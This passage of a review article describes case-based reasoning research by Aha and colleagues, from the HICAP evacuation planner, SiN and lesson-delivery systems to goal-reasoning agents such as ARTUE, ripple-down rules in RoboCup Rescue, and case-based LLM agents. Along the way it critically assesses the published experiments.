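The developers illustrate this with the choice of an assembly area:

1. The planner selects the task of choosing where to gather the evacuees. Standard procedure is to use the embassy, but HICAP also lists alternatives and asks whether there are hostile forces between the embassy and the evacuees.
2. The planner answers "uncertain". A case for exactly that situation becomes a perfect match and moves to the top. If the planner selects it, HICAP adds two subtasks: send an unmanned aircraft to the area, and determine whether hostile forces are present.
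3. Sending the aircraft is a concrete action. The other subtask opens a new conversation, in which the planner chooses the alternative where the aircraft detects hostile forces. This leads to a subtask for dealing with them.
4. A further answer about those forces brings up a case based on Eastern Exit. Its subtasks are to assign an escort that will deter an attack and to escort the evacuees to the embassy. Both are concrete actions, so this part of the plan is complete.

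The planner can change an earlier answer, for instance to prepare a contingency plan. HICAP then re-ranks the cases but leaves the plan as it is until the planner edits it.

A planner who reuses a past episode depends on an accurate record of it, but Muñoz-Avila and his fellow developers published two different accounts of Eastern Exit. *HICAP* states that an escorted transport gathered all the evacuees into the embassy. Their other 1999 paper states that only some of the evacuees assembled there, because escorted transports were not available.

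### Testing HICAP in a battle simulator

The developers tested HICAP on one subtask, moving 64 evacuees from a crossroads to an embassy, in a simulator that the Marine Corps used for training. The four possible plans used armoured trucks or transport helicopters, with or without an armed escort. Hostile teams carried anti-tank missiles in one scenario and anti-aircraft missiles in the other. The developers ran each plan ten times in each scenario, for a total of 80 runs. The table gives average losses, counting evacuees individually and military losses in units such as vehicles or two-person infantry teams.

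| Plan | Anti-tank: evacuees | Friendly units | Hostile units | Anti-air: evacuees | Friendly units | Hostile units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 6.4 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Trucks with tanks | 3.2 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Helicopters | 56.0 | 7.0 | 0 | 64.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Helicopters with escort | 0 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 20.0 | 6.3 | 5.7 |

The researcher who operated HICAP did not know what weapons the hostile teams had and could learn about them only by following up the program's questions. The researcher chose escorted helicopters when the teams had anti-tank missiles and escorted trucks when they had anti-aircraft missiles. All 64 evacuees survived in every run of both plans.

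The researchers compared these choices with three default strategies. Picking a plan at random would save an average of 47.6 evacuees in the anti-tank scenario and 43 in the anti-air scenario. Always sending an escort, with trucks and helicopters equally likely, would save 62.4 and 54. The plan most often used in recent evacuations, trucks with tanks, would save 60.8 and 64.

HICAP's lead over the usual plan comes entirely from the anti-tank scenario, because HICAP chose the usual plan in the other one. The difference in evacuee deaths is weak evidence. The usual plan lost 3.2 evacuees on average, with a standard deviation of 10.1, which is about as high as it can be for ten runs with that average. Nearly all the deaths must therefore have come in a single run that killed about 32 people, or four truckloads. The difference in friendly losses is much more convincing, at 0.8 units for HICAP's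 plan and 7.4 for the usual one.

The comparison was also uneven, because HICAP's operator could find out about the enemy, while the default strategies used no such information. Someone with a short checklist that included the enemy's weapons might have chosen equally well. The test shows that fitting the plan to the threat helps, but not how much of the benefit came from the stored cases and how much from asking about the enemy.

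### SiN

HICAP's conversations can be tedious for routine decisions, and some decisions need arithmetic, such as working out whether a helicopter must refuel in flight. SHOP, a planner from the University of Maryland, breaks down tasks automatically but normally needs a complete set of rules for its subject. In *SiN* (2001), Muñoz-Avila, Aha and colleagues combined SHOP with NaCoDAE so that cases could fill the gaps in the rules.

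SHOP keeps control as long as it has a rule for the current task. When it has none, NaCoDAE takes over if it has suitable cases. Control returns to SHOP if the cases run out or the user rejects them, provided SHOP has a rule to apply. If neither program can proceed, SiN returns to an earlier task and tries another way to break it down. Both programs work from the same description of the situation, so SHOP can use the answers a user gives to NaCoDAE.

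The researchers also proved that any plan SiN produces is one that SHOP could have produced from any complete set of rules consistent with SiN's partial rules and its cases. The plan is therefore valid if the rules and cases are, although it may still be a poor one.

SiN's cases separate preconditions, which must hold, from preferences, which only affect the ranking. One case recommends helicopters, with their availability as a precondition and fine weather as a preference. Another recommends ground transport, with its availability as a precondition and rain and no immediate danger to the evacuees as preferences. When both kinds of transport are available, the answers about weather and danger decide which case ranks higher.

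In a test of SiN on 100 imaginary evacuations, a simulated user who favoured helicopters got plans that took 38.5 hours on average, with casualties among 11% of the evacuees. For a simulated user who favoured ground vehicles, the figures were 48.1 hours and 16%. These differences show that users' preferences shape the plans, which the test was meant to establish. The researchers did not compare SiN's plans with plans that people made without it.

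### Delivering lessons during planning

The armed forces also keep archives of lessons learned from past operations. In *Active Case-Based Reasoning for Lessons Delivery Systems*, Weber, Aha and colleagues examined one archive, the Joint Universal Lesson Learned System, which held 908 lessons. Its search engine did not recognise synonyms or different forms of a word, so users had to phrase their queries carefully. They also had to suspect that a relevant lesson existed, find time to look for it, and interpret it correctly. The researchers' interviews with officers, civilian staff and contractors suggested that potential users saw most military archives as useless.

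The Active Lesson Delivery System (ALDS), a module of HICAP, shows planners relevant lessons without requiring them to search. Each lesson is linked to a planning task and a set of conditions. While the planner works, ALDS compares the current task and situation with the stored lessons, and displays a lesson when the task matches and the conditions are similar enough. If the planner accepts the suggestion, HICAP changes the plan.

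Weber and colleagues give the example of a staging base at a commercial airfield. Past experience showed that military flights can overload civilian air traffic controllers. When the plan reaches the subtask of coordinating with the airfield's controllers, the module would suggest adding subtasks to assign military controllers and transport them to the base.

Aha, Weber and colleagues, in *Bridging the Lesson Distribution Gap* (2001), tested ALDS with 11 lessons from a Navy archive. One of them was to increase a standard medical inventory by a third in a tropical climate. A simulated user produced plans for 100 random situations, once with the lessons and once without. Each plan had 18 steps and used about three lessons on average when they were available. The researchers then ran every plan ten times through an evaluator that they had written, with these average results:

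| Measure | Without lessons | With lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Total duration | 39 h 50 min | 32 h 48 min |
| Time until medical assistance | 29 h 37 min | 24 h 13 min |
| Evacuee casualties | 11.48% | 8.69% |
| Friendly casualties | 9.41% | 6.57% |
| Enemy casualties | 3.08% | 3.14% |

The casualty reductions look large, but Aha and colleagues report significance tests only for the two time measures. The differences in time, with t values of 1.60 and 1.39, are significant at the 10% level only in a one-sided test, and neither is significant at the usual 5% level.

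The test's design is a bigger problem. The researchers based both the evaluator and HICAP's planning knowledge on the available lessons, and arranged the conditions so that lessons would often apply and probably help. Some improvement was therefore almost certain. They also compared planning with lessons to planning without them, although their main claim was that active delivery works better than a searchable archive. They acknowledged that a comparison with an archive would need human subjects, and planned such experiments.

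None of the planning tests involved serving military planners, so it remains unproved that staff under pressure would answer the questions accurately, recognise a bad suggestion, or produce better plans than with their usual methods. Case authoring also remained a problem, because converting lessons into a form that ALDS could use took considerable work.

The developers intended to put HICAP into real use through Interactive Decision Support, a system for planning and monitoring evacuations that the Navy's Space and Naval Warfare Systems Command was building. In their April 1999 progress report, Nau and Munoz-Avila listed this integration and a larger simulation as goals for the project's second year, with controlled studies with military planners to follow. In 2001, Aha and colleagues wrote that HICAP with ALDS had not yet been scheduled for a military training exercise. There seems to be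 no public record that the integration took place.

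## Agents that transfer experience and choose goals

HICAP left every decision to a human planner. By 2009 Aha's group was also building agents, programs that observe an environment and act in it themselves. As Aha noted in *Goal Reasoning* (2018), an unmanned underwater vehicle may be out of contact with its operators for weeks. During that time nobody can guide it or correct its plan, so it has to use earlier experience and sometimes change its goals.

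### Transferring experience

Transfer learning applies experience from one task, the source, to another, the target. Researchers measure it by running a program with and without the source experience and comparing its starting score, rate of improvement and final score.

*The Case for Case-Based Transfer Learning* (Klenk, Aha and Molineaux, 2011) describes three ways to use CBR for transfer learning. The first uses one case library for both tasks, without distinguishing old cases from new ones. The second uses CBR to learn one or both tasks separately, while another component transfers knowledge between them. The third uses CBR to transfer the knowledge, by finding how the tasks correspond, and a different method for the learning.

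Their example of a single library is a program that Matthew Klenk and Kenneth Forbus built to answer questions like those in the Advanced Placement physics exam. In one question, an astronaut on an airless planet throws a baseball upward at 4 metres per second and it rises 5 metres, and the task is to find the acceleration due to gravity. The hard part is seeing which equations and assumptions apply. The ball's speed at the top is zero, so $v^2=2gh$ and $g=4^2/(2\times5)=1.6$ m/s².

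Each case in this program is a worked solution like those at the back of a textbook. Given a new question about an alien throwing a rock on an asteroid, for example, the program picks the three worked solutions that share the most features with the question, chooses the one whose structure fits best, and carries over its assumptions, including zero speed at the highest point. A rule-based solver then does the algebra.

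The Educational Testing Service and the company Cycorp wrote 460 questions for the test, all variations on four types. The program started with 20 worked solutions and faced six kinds of new question. For five kinds, it answered every question correctly from the first quiz, including questions that changed the numbers, added irrelevant details or replaced the everyday objects. It started at 75% on questions that combined ideas from several source problems, because a check on its inferences blocked a necessary assumption. The average head start was 95.8 percentage points.

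A head start that large means the program without source experience scored zero on its first quiz, because it had no worked solutions from which to take equations. The result shows how much a program can do with 20 examples when people have already translated the questions into formal logic, but the program without that experience was easy to beat.

Aha, Molineaux and Sukthankar applied CBR to two separate learning tasks in Rush 2008, a simulation of American football with eight players a side. The source task was to recognise which of eight plays the defending team had chosen. The program stored one example of each play, described by the defenders' movements over the first three time steps, and classified new plays by their nearest neighbours.

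The target task was to control the quarterback, who could pass to one of four teammates, move in one of four directions or stand still. The program learned this by trial and error, with a reward that depended on how each play ended. Its cases recorded the rewards it expected from each action in a given state. The only features of a state were the time step and the predicted defensive play.

After training, the offence gained about 10 yards on average with the play recogniser and about 3 yards without it. The recogniser gave no advantage at the start of training, because an untrained learner of this kind acts at random. The version without the recogniser received a random prediction instead, which probably slowed its learning by dividing its experience among eight meaningless labels. A version that ignored the prediction would have been a fairer comparison. Klenk and colleagues liken the test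 to an ablation, an experiment that removes a component to measure what it contributes.

For CBR as the means of passing knowledge, the example is another program by Klenk and Forbus, which learned the physics of rotation from the physics of straight-line motion. It starts with the equation for distance and arrives at the one for angle:

$$d=v_it+\tfrac12at^2\quad\longrightarrow\quad\theta=\omega_it+\tfrac12\alpha t^2$$

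When the program fails a rotation problem, it receives the worked solution and retrieves the most analogous straight-line solution. It works out which terms correspond and uses them to rewrite its equations, including some that do not appear in the worked solution. Then it tries the problem again and keeps the new equations only if it succeeds.

Klenk and Forbus tested the program on five problems in all 120 possible orders. The control version had no analogy to use, but whenever it failed a problem, it received the correct equations for it. After a single rotation problem, the transfer version could solve all the others. The control version solved the last problem only 80% of the time, as would happen if one of the five needed an equation that none of the others used. The advantage was smaller in the opposite direction, from rotation to straight-line motion. The test was small, but its results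 are better evidence of transfer than they would be if the control version had received no equations.

A single library would probably have failed here. As Klenk and his co-authors point out, most CBR systems retrieve cases by matching features, so they have trouble finding a useful precedent described in a different vocabulary.

### Choosing a new goal

Goal reasoning is an agent's ability to form, select and change its own goals while it acts. Aha considers it useful where the operator is not always available and nobody can specify the right goal for every situation in advance. His group's first model of goal reasoning was goal-driven autonomy, which Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) introduced in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*. Their agent, ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), controlled ships and aircraft in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator for training Navy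 officers in anti-submarine warfare.

In one of the three scenarios, a ship is identifying nearby vessels when a submarine attacks it unexpectedly. Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011), in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, explain the method behind each step. Applied to this scenario, the cycle would run roughly as follows:

1. Predict: an HTN planner called SHOP2 breaks the goal of identifying vessels into actions, and ARTUE records what should be true after each one.
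2. Detect a discrepancy: ARTUE compares the facts it expected with those it observes. Damage to the ship appears only among the observed facts.
3. Explain: ARTUE looks for a cause, using a program that keeps track of which conclusions depend on which assumptions. A hidden submarine would account for the damage.
4. Form a goal: a rule written by an expert links this situation to the goal of finding and destroying the submarine.
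5. Choose: ARTUE compares the priorities of its pending goals and sends the chosen one to the planner.

None of these steps used stored cases. Molineaux and his co-authors reported that ARTUE performed well and that every component contributed. *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* (Klenk, Molineaux and Aha, 2012) later compared ARTUE with a program that planned once at the start and one that replanned whenever something unexpected happened. ARTUE did better in scenarios that involved hidden objects or facts, or opportunities outside the original mission. In the Iceberg scenario, for example, a cargo ship meets a storm and a sinking vessel. A program that only replans might find a safer route for the cargo, but it would have no goal of rescuing anyone.

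In *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, McKenney and Ruml (2023) dispute the need for a separate goal-reasoning component. Their agent has one permanent goal, to minimise the cost of events, such as 80 for losing a cargo ship and 40 for losing the Navy ship. Before each move, it generates many possible positions for the hidden submarines, plans ahead for each, and picks the action with the lowest average cost.

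They tested this agent on a 7-by-7 grid with four cargo ships and one to three submarines. Over 200 random worlds, it did better than fixed patrols and simple reactive strategies, and only a version that could see every submarine beat it. The ship patrolled and went after submarines, although nobody had programmed it to do either. McKenney and Ruml also consider ARTUE's ablation weak evidence, arguing that removing a carburettor stops an engine even though fuel injection might be better.

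The objection to the ablation is sound, but their experiment doesn't settle the matter because they never ran ARTUE on the grid. Their agent also had unlimited time to think between moves and started with a reasonable model of how submarines behave. Somebody still had to decide that a cargo ship was worth twice as much as the Navy ship, so people were still setting the priorities, but in a table of costs instead of in ARTUE's rules.

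### Learning goals from an expert

Other versions of goal reasoning also used cases. In *Goal-Driven Autonomy with Case-Based Reasoning*, Muñoz-Avila, Jaidee and colleagues (2010) gave a video game agent two hand-built case libraries. One supplied the state the agent should expect, and the other matched discrepancies to new goals.

Powell and colleagues replaced ARTUE's goal rules with cases that an expert supplies during training. In their agent, T-ARTUE, a case records the situation, the discrepancy, its explanation, the right goal and that goal's importance. T-ARTUE retrieves the most similar case and adopts its goal, but it is more likely to ask the expert instead the poorer the match is.

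Each situation contains 40 to 70 facts, of which one to five usually matter, so T-ARTUE has the same problem with irrelevant attributes that IB3 failed to solve. It looks for combinations of facts that recur in at least three cases with the same goal and asks the expert whether they are the reason for that goal. For example, if signs of a storm recur in cases where the ship should seek shelter, and the expert confirms the link, T-ARTUE gives those signs more weight and the helicopter's position less.

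The researchers trained T-ARTUE 30 times in each of two scenarios and repeated the process ten times. T-ARTUE reached 90% of the performance of ARTUE's hand-written rules after 5 trials in a submarine hunt and after 15 in the Iceberg scenario. It asked an average of 26.9 questions in the submarine hunt and 11.2 in Iceberg.

The expert in these tests was a program that always gave the right answer and criticised T-ARTUE's mistakes after each trial. When the researchers made the program overlook some mistakes, T-ARTUE learned more slowly, but its eventual performance was not much worse. Without any criticism, T-ARTUE sometimes failed completely, because its questions alone could not correct a wrong early assumption.

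### Tests on vehicles and in air combat

Wilson, McMahon and colleagues adapted ARTUE's design for a small underwater vehicle. While surveying an area of Chesapeake Bay, the vehicle had to ignore the engine noise of a passing surface craft but retreat if the craft searched for it with sonar. It responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in all six trials in the bay, where the surface craft was still simulated. The trials showed that the software could run on the vehicle's limited computing power. They tested goal reasoning only lightly, since a rule already linked sonar pings to the goal of retreating.

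Aha also describes a harder test in simulated long-range air combat. The Tactical Battle Manager controls unmanned aircraft that fly alongside a human pilot. It uses case-based reasoning to recognise what hostile aircraft are doing, and rules to decide whether to change its goal. In 200 battles between teams of four, without a human pilot, it won 165 and lost 5 against an agent designed with the help of former fighter pilots. Against a version of itself with simpler components, it won 127 and lost 50.

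The first result is hard to credit to goal reasoning alone, because the Battle Manager also had a set of team tactics and learned models of the weapons. It also predicted the outcome of each plan with the same simulator in which the battles took place, an advantage that a real aircraft would lack.

### ActorSim and rules from corrections

Goal-driven autonomy has no explicit way to suspend a goal or revise one whose plan cannot work, so the group developed a goal lifecycle. In this lifecycle, the agent forms a goal, selects it, generates possible plans, commits to one, carries it out and evaluates events as it does so. If something goes wrong, the agent can repair the plan, try another, postpone the goal or drop it. ActorSim, a toolkit from the Naval Research Laboratory, implements this lifecycle.

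Programmers originally wrote ActorSim's goal rules in Java and had to anticipate every situation. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (Brameld, Castro and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for a trainer to teach the rules by correcting mistakes. This joint study by the University of New South Wales and the Navy laboratory used RoboCup Rescue, a competition simulator in which fire engines, ambulances and police respond to an earthquake.

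Ripple-down rules are rules with exceptions, a method first developed so that pathologists could teach a program to interpret blood tests. Training starts with a default, such as giving a person no goal. If the trainer sees someone buried under rubble, the correction goes like this:

1. The trainer pauses the simulation, rewinding it if the mistake happened earlier, and assigns the goal of digging the person out.
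2. The trainer picks the property that justifies the goal, in this case that the person is buried.
3. The system adds an exception to the default: if a person is buried, dig them out. It also stores a copy of the person's state, called a cornerstone case.
4. If the rule later gives a wrong answer, the system shows the trainer an old case that fits the rule beside the new one. The difference that the trainer points out becomes the condition of a further exception.

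A separate set of rules ranks the goals, so that rescuing people comes before scouting buildings. The trainer taught the first rules in a small test city and reused them in Kobe, where he or she had to add one for clearing a blocked road if a civilian was trapped there. The rules then worked unchanged in Montreal.

| | Test city | Kobe | Montreal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 5 | 200 | 100 |
| Emergency agents | 3 | 90 | 36 |
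| Buildings | 37 | 757 | 927 |
| Roads | 58 | 1,602 | 3,059 |
| Goals created | 99 | 1,305 | 1,380 |

Apart from the defaults, the paper lists only ten rules, so a few corrections had a large effect. Brameld and colleagues state that the new version can handle at least ten times as many goals as the old one, but they report no run of the old version for comparison. Many of the goals also result from the size of the map, because every unscouted building gets one. The researchers don't report how many civilians survived or how the system compared with other teams' programs. The system took between one and ten seconds to respond, but the competition allows only one. They attribute the delay to unoptimised code that checks every person, building and road in turn.

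Ripple-down rules and T-ARTUE's cases both start from a specific situation that an expert has judged. T-ARTUE stores the situation and generalises from it when a new one arrives, much as a lazy learner does. A ripple-down rule generalises when the correction is made, and the stored case is then used only to help write later exceptions and, potentially, to explain decisions.

The rules are easier to inspect, and because the trainer chooses the property, the system doesn't have to learn which of dozens of facts matter. But a rule applies only when its conditions hold exactly. If a situation falls slightly outside them, the system uses another rule or the default, while T-ARTUE can still use the nearest case, though that case may not suit the situation. The order of the rules also matters, because as printed they would send someone to scout a burning building before anyone tried to put out the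 fire, unless the trainer added an exception.

### Cases for language models

Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on huge collections of text to produce new text, have given CBR researchers a new way to adapt old solutions. Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli survey the idea in *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (2025). They cite a 2001 paper on lessons learned systems by Weber, Aha and Becerra-Fernandez, though they describe it as work on text classification. They draw much more on the 2010 video-game agent that Aha worked on.

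In their scheme a case also records background details such as the time and the source. To compare a new problem $q$ with a stored problem $P$, the system converts each text into an embedding $E$, a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and measures the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(q,P)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(P)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(P)\rVert}$$

Texts with similar meanings score close to 1 even if they share few words. This would have helped users of the military lesson archives whose search engine missed synonyms. The LLM receives the new problem and the best cases, then writes an adapted solution. The system keeps the result as a new case if it is novel, effective and general enough. Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation also gives an LLM retrieved text, but it usually draws on reference documents and doesn't add its own solved problems to the collection.

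Several of the review's claims rest on other researchers' experiments. DS-Agent, a system that uses past solutions to automate data science, succeeded on every task in its development stage. In deployment with GPT-4, it succeeded on the first attempt 99% of the time. Other studies found that retrieved cases improved answers to legal questions, the detection of logical fallacies and the generation of Python code, though two of the review's authors took part in the code study. In a study of medical triage, users gave the highest trust ratings when shown the nearest case and told how it differed from the current one. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so DS-Agent's figures don't show how much stored cases would help the far stronger models of 2026.

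Hatalis and colleagues propose the review's own framework but ran no new experiments, and they give no values for the weights and thresholds in their formulas. A table rates capacity to adapt as "high" for CBR agents, "moderate" for ordinary retrieval and "limited" for step-by-step reasoning, but gives no measurements to support the ratings. They also define a score for how well an agent explains itself and assert that CBR agents score higher, but the evidence they offer is the triage users' trust ratings and similar findings.

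Their plan for goal reasoning is also untested with LLMs. It reuses the two case libraries of the 2010 agent, and the supporting evidence is that this agent outperformed versions that used rules or only replanned in a video game. The proposed algorithm omits ARTUE's step of working out what caused a discrepancy before choosing a new goal.
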